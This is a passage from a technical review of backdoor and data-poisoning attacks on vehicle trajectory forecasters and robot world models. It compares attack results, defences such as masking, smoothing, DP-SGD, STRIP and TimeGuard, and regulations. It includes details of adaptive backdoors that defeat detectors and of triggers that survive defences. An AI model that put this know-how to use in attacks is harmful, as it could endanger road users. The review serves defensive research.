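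At the 5% poisoning rate, the planned path was unsafe in 93% of the clips where the model erased the yellow rider. This supports the claim that the false prediction caused the unsafe path, since VaVAM did not learn to ignore riders from its own training paths. The reaction to the control objects was weaker but not negligible, and it is unclear how much of it came from the poisoning without the clean model's results for those objects.

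The test is open-loop, meaning that the paths were planned from recorded clips and no simulated car followed them. The paper states that it did not measure closed-loop collisions. It counts a path as unsafe if it ends at least 1.0 (presumably metres) ahead of the car, so braking late or steering around the rider could also count. The sample also seems small. The appendix lists only 28 triggered validation clips at this poisoning rate, although most of the percentages would fit a set of 80 better.

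This is the hidden hazard from the worked example, and replanning might not correct it. A braking manoeuvre soon leaves the forecaster's input, but the rider remains visible and could reactivate the backdoor in every new prediction. When the rider appeared in only some of the four input frames, the joint rate fell only to 64.8%. A separate detector that stops the car for any object ahead could prevent the collision, but the experiment did not include one.

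An attacker would not need to be present, because anyone who rode towards the car in similar clothing could activate the backdoor and become its victim.

### Simulated bodies that replan

Two other attacks on world models ran in closed loop, on simulated robots and control tasks instead of cars. SWAAP (Hu and colleagues, June 2026) has no trigger, so it is ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor. It makes the model's predictions slightly wrong in ways that lead the planner to choose poor actions.

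In the main experiments, the victim fine-tuned a world model on 5,000 recorded steps, of which the attacker had altered 10%. The planner compared 512 action sequences, carried out only the first action of the best one, and then planned again. SWAAP lowered the average score of a simulated running dog from 637 to 478, while random alterations lowered it to 607. In one robot-arm task, pushing an object, random alterations did more damage than SWAAP. The results on most tasks nonetheless show that constant replanning does not fully protect against a model that is wrong at every step. When the researchers replaced the model with one designed to mislead the planner, the dog scored only 270, so altering the data did less than half as much damage as replacing the model.

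In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor by training a malicious world model and supplying it to the victim. The trigger is a visual change, by default a red patch, which the researchers added digitally to the camera images. It shifts the model's internal state to a point chosen by the attacker. The attacker has shaped the model's predictions at that point so that the victim's own planner ranks the attacker's action highest.

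The trigger reduced a simulated arm's success rate from 78% to 11% at reaching for a target and from 82% to 1% at pushing an object. In one test of the reaching task, the trigger appeared only between steps 100 and 199. The arm followed the attacker's action during those steps, but once the trigger disappeared, replanning returned it to its task, which it completed in every run. A car that has just failed to anticipate another vehicle cutting in may not have time to recover.

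In another test, Riaño and colleagues removed the part of the attack that accounts for the planner's search. The model no longer steered the arm towards the attacker's chosen action, but the arm still completed its task only 4% of the time when the trigger was present. An attacker who corrupts a forecaster without knowing the planner might likewise disrupt the vehicle's driving without controlling what it does.

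### The missing closed-loop test

No study discussed here poisons a forecaster's training data and then tests how a vehicle drives using the resulting forecasts.

| | Poisoned training data | Forecasts other vehicles' paths | Vehicle or robot acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaoud and colleagues; Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Apollo case | No | Yes | Yes, in simulation |
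| Lou and colleagues, test vehicle | No | Yes | Yes, on a real car |
| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation |
| *BadDreamer* | Yes | No, predicts video | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation |
| Riaño and colleagues | No, malicious finished model | No | Yes, in simulation |

The temporal-logic researchers leave modular driving systems to future work. It is reasonable to expect a poisoned forecaster to cause at least some sudden braking, since false cut-ins did so in Apollo and on a real car. Whether and how often it would cause crashes is unknown.

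A test could run a poisoned forecaster with an ordinary planner in a driving simulator, where one simulated car performs the trigger. It would need the same runs with a clean forecaster for comparison. It should count collisions separately from hard braking, and include cases where the forecaster predicts a hazard that doesn't exist and cases where it misses a real one. Repeating the runs with different forecasting intervals would show how long the trigger must keep working before the planner can no longer recover.

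## Tests of defences

A company can look for a backdoor in the training data, train the model in a way that weakens any backdoor, or test and repair the finished model. In most experiments so far, the researchers who designed an attack also chose the defences to test against it. They had little reason to tune those defences, so a failure may be due as much to poor settings as to the method.

### Checking the data before training

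Messaoud and colleagues used the map to find paths that leave the road. About 5% did so in clean nuScenes data. The share rose to 9% when 10% of samples contained the false right turn, and to about 17% when 30% did. With false braking at the same rates, it fell slightly, to 4% and 3%, presumably because a braking car covers less ground. An off-road check can therefore reveal the turn but not the braking.

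Both figures for the turn are consistent with 5% of genuine paths and 45% of false turns leaving the road. At those rates, 10% poisoning gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%, and 30% poisoning gives 17%. The check would then miss 55% of the false turns. If every off-road sample were deleted from the dataset with 10% poisoning, about 6% of the remaining samples would be poisoned, and 5% was enough for this attack to work.

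Messaoud and colleagues also used k-means clustering to group samples by the shape of their future paths, so that a person could inspect a few from each group. They report that inspecting fewer than 200 of 9,041 samples would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample, even if only 5% of samples were poisoned.

That sounds like a large saving, but random sampling does better. If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, the chance that $n$ random samples contain no poison is $(1-p)^n$, so a 99% chance of including some requires

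$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The table gives approximate values for a dataset much larger than the sample. The last column assumes that the inspector recognises only one in five poisoned samples.

| Share poisoned | Samples needed if the inspector recognises all poison | Samples needed if the inspector recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 230 |
| 5% | 90 | 460 |
| 1% | 460 | 2,300 |
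| 0.1% | 4,600 | 23,000 |

Clustering helps only if it concentrates the poison strongly. Suppose all the poison ends up in one of ten equal clusters. At a 5% poisoning rate, half of that cluster is poisoned, so seven samples from each cluster are enough, or 70 in total. At a 0.1% rate with 20 equal clusters, only 2% of the affected cluster is poisoned. The inspector then needs about 230 samples from each cluster, or 4,600 in total, the same as with random sampling. The method would work better if the poison happened to form a small cluster of odd paths.

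The researchers also used the true share of poison in each cluster to calculate how many of its samples to inspect, but a real defender doesn't know that share. They assumed that a person can recognise a poisoned sample, which is doubtful for false braking because it looks like any other braking.

### Masking and smoothing

Messaoud and colleagues next hid parts of the input during training to stop the model from relying on the trigger. They tested this on composite triggers, which combine a movement with a position. The table shows changes in average error. A higher error against the false path is better for the defender.

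| Hidden during training | Clean error without poisoning | Error against false path, 10% poisoned | Error against false path, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past positions except the last | up 0.02 m | up 2 m | up 0.3 m |
| Half of the past positions | up 0.5 m | up 0.5 m | changed by about 0.1 m |
| Three quarters of the other vehicles | up about 0.1 m | up to 7.5 m | up 0.8 m |

Hiding vehicles was the most effective defence. At 10% poisoning, the forecasts were only about a metre closer to the false path than those of an unpoisoned model. This makes sense because the trigger vehicle is also hidden three times out of four, so the model sees the trigger together with the false path in only 2.5% of its samples, and the false path without any trigger in another 7.5%. At 30% poisoning, the trigger still appears in 7.5% of samples, and the backdoor survives.

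Messaoud and colleagues conclude that masking does not remove the threat. That is true when 30% of the data is poisoned, but few attackers could alter that much. The result at 10% is among the most promising for any defence of a vehicle forecaster. The researchers did not report results at 5% or below, where masking might work even better.

The loss of accuracy may not be as small on other datasets. On nuScenes, Jost and colleagues found that a forecaster did little better with the surrounding vehicles than without them, so masking most of them reduces accuracy only slightly there. An average could also hide a few scenes in which the model has learned to give too little weight to the car in front. And masking other vehicles offers no protection when the trigger is in the target vehicle's own movement, as in the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues.

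Smoothing replaces each recorded position with an average of neighbouring positions in the same track, which removes small, sudden changes. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues smoothed the training data for the forecaster HiVT, which raised an unpoisoned model's average error from 0.66 to 0.78 m. The table gives the results for poisoned models, with and without the bent roads that disguise the attack.

| Training data | Error on clean inputs | Error with trigger | tCA | tASR |
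|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised poison, no smoothing | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| Disguised poison, smoothed | 2.18 m | 2.94 m | 74.2% | 88.4% |
| Undisguised poison, smoothed | 2.41 m | 2.61 m | 70.7% | 64.1% |

The model's errors suggest that the disguised attack survives smoothing less well than Pourkeshavarz and colleagues claim. The trigger added 2.92 m to the error without smoothing but only 0.76 m with it, because the model had become much worse on ordinary inputs. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues cite the small fall in tASR, from 91.1% to 88.4%, but tASR compares the poisoned model with a clean one, so it counts this general damage as attack success.

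Smoothing considerably weakened the trigger's own effect, but it left the forecaster too inaccurate to be useful. The poisoned model's error was 2.18 m, compared with 0.78 m for smoothed clean data. A company that knew what error to expect could at least tell that something was wrong. The paper does not explain why smoothing harmed the poisoned model so much more than the clean one.

Against some triggers, smoothing does nothing at all. For a car with constant acceleration $a$ and positions recorded at intervals of $h$ seconds, the average of three neighbouring positions is

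$$\frac{s(t-h)+s(t)+s(t+h)}{3} = s(t) + \frac{a h^2}{3}$$

When a car brakes evenly, this kind of smoothing shifts every point by the same amount. A car that brakes at 5 m/s², recorded every half second, appears about 42 cm further back throughout, but its speeds and braking do not change. They could change only at the ends of the track, where a neighbouring point is missing. The smoothing would therefore leave the even two-second stop that Messaoud and colleagues used as a trigger almost unchanged.

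*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* tested smoothing on poisoned driving policies. When the attacker's target action was sudden braking, smoothing cut mission failures with the trigger present from 100% to between 21% and 31%, depending on the map. When the target was a sudden left turn, every run still failed. The trigger, two cars passing together, appears to have been the same in both cases, so smoothing probably acted on the false braking and not on the trigger. The paper suggests that the turn survives smoothing because it involves both steering and speed. It gives no results for smoothed policies driving without the trigger, so whether smoothing worsens normal driving is unknown.

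### Limiting the influence of each sample

Another training-time defence limits how far any sample can move the model's parameters. In its usual form, called DP-SGD, it shortens every sample's gradient $g_i$ to at most a length $C$, adds up the gradients in a batch of $B$ samples, and mixes in random noise $\eta$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \eta\right)$$

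One might expect this to work well against Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, whose attacker deliberately poisons samples with large gradients. In their test of a defence of this kind, it hardly did:

| Model | tCA without defence | tCA with defence | tASR without defence | tASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 95.3% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| MMTransformer | 84.2% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 74.0% |

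The largest fall in tASR is 4.6 percentage points. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a 6% improvement, which matches this fall as a proportion of the original 78.6%. They attribute the weak effect to how realistic the bent roads are. But they took their clipping and noise values from earlier work, so stricter clipping might stop more of the attack, probably with a greater loss of accuracy.

DP-SGD did no better against the temporal-logic attack. The poisoned policies failed in every triggered run on all three maps, with either target action. Some drove slightly further before turning and hitting the roadside. The researchers suspect that their poisoned samples do not produce unusual gradients, which would leave DP-SGD little to clip.

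### Inspecting and repairing a trained model

A poisoned image classifier often represents poisoned and clean samples differently in its internal layers, so a defender can look for two separate groups. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues reduced the internal representations of the forecaster AgentFormer to two dimensions and plotted them. They found that poisoned and clean samples overlapped, and concluded that this type of inspection cannot work against their attack. They report no detection rate, and a single plot of one model is weak evidence for this conclusion because groups that overlap in two dimensions may still separate in more.

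If a company cannot find the poisoned data, it may still try to remove the backdoor with more training. Xu and colleagues let the defender train the model for 30 more passes on 30% of the original clean training samples. The table shows errors for forecasts of body motion one second ahead.

| | Clean error, before and after | Error against attacker's motion, before and after | Error against attacker's motion, unpoisoned model |
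|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, Human3.6M | 121.1 → 122.7 mm | 7.1 → 21.7 mm | 168.5 mm |
| HRI, CMU-Mocap | 87.3 → 88.0 mm | 7.4 → 16.1 mm | 239.5 mm |

Fine-tuning closed only 9% of the gap to an unpoisoned model on Human3.6M and 4% on CMU-Mocap, and the backdoor remained precise enough to be useful to an attacker. If a defender did have the clean 30% of the data, they could also discard the poisoned model and train a new one on it. Xu and colleagues do not report how accurate that new model would be, which a company would need to know to choose between retraining and fine-tuning.

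Riaño and colleagues tested repairs on latent world models, where the attacker had supplied a malicious finished model instead of poisoned data. On the simulated arm's reaching task, the results were:

| Repair | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Triggered steps close to attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 11% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 81% | 8% | 39% |
| Removing 10% of units, then fine-tuning | 82% | 7% | 39% |
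| Copying a fine-tuned teacher's attention | 67% | 5% | 27% |
| Removing 80% of units that look suspicious | 32% | 16% | 23% |

Fine-tuning removed much of the attacker's control over which action the arm chose, but the arm still failed at its task whenever the trigger appeared. A defender who measured only how closely the arm's actions matched the attacker's target would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

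Fine-tuning a simulated walker at a high learning rate eventually removed the triggered failure, but it also lowered the walker's score without the trigger from 961 to 670. With the trigger, the repaired walker scored 648. When there was little clean data, the same procedure destroyed almost all normal performance. Forecasters trained on poisoned data may be easier to repair because their attacker cannot shape the parameters directly, but the body-motion result gives little reason to expect this.

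### Catching the trigger at run time

A run-time detector flags suspicious inputs without changing the model. STRIP, which comes from research on image classifiers, blends each input with several clean ones. The output for a clean input changes with the blend, while a strong trigger keeps forcing the same output. Riaño and colleagues applied STRIP to the planner's actions and measured the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

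The detector scored 1.00 on a red patch and 0.72 on a fainter pattern spread across the image. A version that needed less computation, which compared the model's internal representations of blended inputs, scored 1.00 on both. The researchers then retrained the backdoor so that it ignored blended inputs. The second detector's score fell to 0.49, and the attack still succeeded in over 96% of triggered episodes.

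This method does not transfer directly to vehicle tracks, because averaging two traffic scenes may put cars inside buildings, whereas the average of two photographs is still a picture of sorts. A more natural test for a forecasting model is to remove one vehicle at a time and check whether the forecast changes too much.

Messaoud and colleagues (2025) propose a filter that drops vehicles with unusually high attention weights. A car behind the target may well have a high weight if it determines the forecast, but a car that brakes hard in front of the target should have a high weight too. The filter could therefore remove a vehicle that matters, and would be most likely to do so when one vehicle matters a great deal. Without the braking car, the model might forecast that the target will continue at full speed.

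The weights add up to one, so they also depend on the number of vehicles. The average weight is 0.05 with 20 vehicles in view and 0.5 with two. A fixed threshold that suits a busy junction could therefore remove the only other car on an empty road. A vehicle with a modest weight can also change the forecast considerably, because the network multiplies the weight by the vehicle's value vector.

A researcher could test this with Roelofs and colleagues' labels by counting how many of the road users marked as relevant the filter removes. A company could also reduce the risk by forecasting with and without the suspicious vehicle and passing both results to the planner, so that the car would drive more cautiously but still account for a real hazard. The filter would not stop a trigger performed by the target vehicle, because the model has to observe that vehicle to forecast its motion.

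Detection also leaves open what the vehicle should do next. Riaño and colleagues point out that a controller has to output an action at every step and cannot refuse. A detector in a car would therefore need a safe fallback, such as a forecast that assumes constant speed. An attacker who could trigger that fallback at will would still have some influence over the car.

### Lessons from other time series

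Researchers have tested defences more systematically on forecasters of traffic flow, weather and similar measurements. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from other fields and added their own, TimeGuard. They tested the defences against attacks including BACKTIME, by Lin and colleagues, which in these tests altered 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series.

The table gives results, averaged over three forecasters, for this attack on a dataset of road-traffic measurements. As before, a high error against the attacker's pattern is good for the defender.

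| Defence | Needs trusted clean data | Clean error | Error against attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering samples by internal representation (Spectral) | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Isolating samples by training loss (ABL) | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Best earlier defence (PDB) | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why the older methods fail. First, filters that accept or reject a whole sample miss the poison when only some of the sample's series are altered, because the clean series dominate the result. A check on a whole traffic scene could miss one altered car in the same way. Second, methods that look for poison in the training loss fail because the model soon fits poisoned and clean samples about equally well.

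The three run-time detectors tested were barely better than guessing, and the best had an average AUC of 0.55. They were also slow. On the traffic data, 200 forecasts took 2.5 seconds without a detector and 278 seconds with STRIP. That is about 1.4 seconds per forecast with STRIP, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 28 metres.

TimeGuard instead tries to build a trusted part of the training data, one series at a time:

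1. It trains a second model to run backwards, from the future to the past. The attacker has linked the trigger to what follows it, but not the other way round, so samples that this model reconstructs well are more likely to be clean.
2. It compares each sample with its nearest neighbours. Poisoned samples tend to resemble one another closely, so it favours samples that differ from their neighbours.
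3. It trains the forecaster on samples that pass both checks, then gradually adds others that have a low training loss and are still unlike their neighbours. In the main tests, it stops at half of the data.

The score in step 2 is the average distance to the $K$ nearest samples,

$$S(x_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} \left(1 - r(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

where $r$ is a correlation that gives most weight to the moment between past and future. Nguyen and colleagues support this step with a theorem for a simplified forecaster. It says that the triggered forecast can be guaranteed to come close to the attacker's target only when the poisoned inputs lie close to the triggered one. An attacker who spreads the poison out to avoid detection therefore risks weakening the backdoor.

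TimeGuard was tested against an attacker who knew about both of its checks. The error between its forecasts and the attacker's pattern, which is higher when the defence works better, fell from 39.3 to 30.6. This was still twice the 15.3 of an undefended model. Training with TimeGuard took 1.6 times as long as usual.

The results are weaker on ETTm1, a dataset of measurements from electricity transformers. When tested there against BACKTIME, the defence raised the error against the attacker's pattern only from 0.81 to 1.44. It also raised the clean error by 14%, although the paper's summary gives the loss of clean performance as within 5%. The earlier defence PDB did almost equally well on this dataset. The main comparisons also lack an unpoisoned model's error against the attacker's pattern, so they do not show how much of the backdoor remained. Nguyen and colleagues report further tests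 against BadTime, a 2025 attack by Xiang and colleagues on longer-range forecasts.

TimeGuard might not work on vehicle tracks and would have to be tested on driving data. Correlation ignores scale, so braking from 5 m/s and from 15 m/s would count as identical, which would help to group the poisoned samples that Messaoud and colleagues made. But genuine stops have much the same shape, and so do the tracks of the many cars in nuScenes that drive straight at a steady speed. A method that favours unusual samples might discard these genuine tracks and keep samples with a rare trigger.

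In the European Space Agency's public contest, *Trojan Horse Hunt*, entrants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. They knew there was a trigger to find, whereas a carmaker would first have to work out whether its model had one. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a defence based on reconstructing the trigger left the error against the attacker's pattern almost unchanged, at 14.4 compared with 14.2 without it.

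Reconstructing a trigger might be easier for a vehicle forecaster, because one car's past in nuScenes contains few numbers. A program could add a car to many scenes and search for the movement that changes the forecasts most. But unpoisoned forecasters also react strongly to some irrelevant cars. Riaño and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for hidden triggers in world models. The scores of clean and poisoned models overlapped unless the defender already knew the attacker's internal target.

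### What certified robustness guarantees

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues), presented at CVPR in 2025, gives a mathematical guarantee for forecasts. The method runs the forecaster on many noisy copies of the same input and combines the results. From this it derives bounds that the combined forecast $F_\theta$ cannot leave as long as the input changes by no more than a radius $R$:

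$$\text{lower} \le F_\theta(X + \delta) \le \text{upper} \quad \text{for every } \lVert \delta \rVert \le R$$

The parameters $\theta$ are fixed in this statement. Poisoning changes $\theta$ before anyone calculates the bounds, so the guarantee holds for the poisoned model as it would for a clean one. If the input already contains the trigger, the method can certify that the false forecast is stable.

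A trigger can also be much larger than the radius a guarantee can realistically cover. A car that brakes from 10 m/s to a stop in two seconds ends up 10 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. A guarantee for errors of a few centimetres does not cover such a difference, though it is still useful against the small run-time changes it was designed for.

A guarantee against poisoning would have to cover every model that could result from altering a given number of training samples. One way to get such a guarantee is to divide the data into separate groups, train a model on each, and take the median of their forecasts for each coordinate. Each altered sample can then affect only one model, and the median stays within the range of the unaffected models' forecasts as long as those models are in the majority.

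This defence requires splitting the training data into many small groups. To withstand 1,609 altered nuScenes samples (5%), a company would need at least 3,219 groups, with ten training samples in each. If the altered samples all came from 32 scenes, and each scene stayed within one group, 65 groups would be enough. Each would contain at most about 15 scenes, which is still very little for training a forecaster. Taking the median of several possible futures can also produce a path that nobody would drive.

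### Provenance and rules

Records of where data came from can stop some attacks that are hard to detect in the samples themselves. A company can compare a downloaded dataset with the organisers' checksums, keep every version it trained on, and log who changed each track. A checksum does not help if the data were already false when the organisers published them, which is a risk because outside firms often do the annotation. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* notes that nuScenes credits Scale AI for its labels.

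Checking random samples against the raw sensor recordings would reduce some of that risk. If 5% of samples were poisoned, a second team that redrew the tracks for 90 random samples would have a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned sample. The team would only have to check whether the car in the lidar recording really braked, not judge whether the manoeuvre looks suspicious. This would not expose an attacker who staged the movements on the road, and it would need thousands of samples at very low poisoning rates.

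Three official documents bear on such controls, and they apply to vehicles in different ways.

UN Regulation No. 155 covers cars, vans, lorries and buses in countries that apply it, and makes approval of a vehicle type depend on how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity. The manufacturer has to assess risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of example threats does not include poisoned training data, but a full risk assessment could hardly omit a known threat of this kind. The regulation sets no test for poisoning and no limit on how much unverified data a company may use.

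Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, requiring high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. It does not apply directly to motor vehicles, which are among the products that keep their own approval rules under the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. A carmaker's duties on data poisoning therefore depend on what those rules contain.

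*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes backdoor poisoning from poisoning that makes a model perform worse in general. It also discusses defences such as cleaning the training data and reconstructing triggers. A carmaker can use the taxonomy to organise a risk assessment, but it is voluntary guidance for machine learning as a whole and sets no requirements for vehicles.
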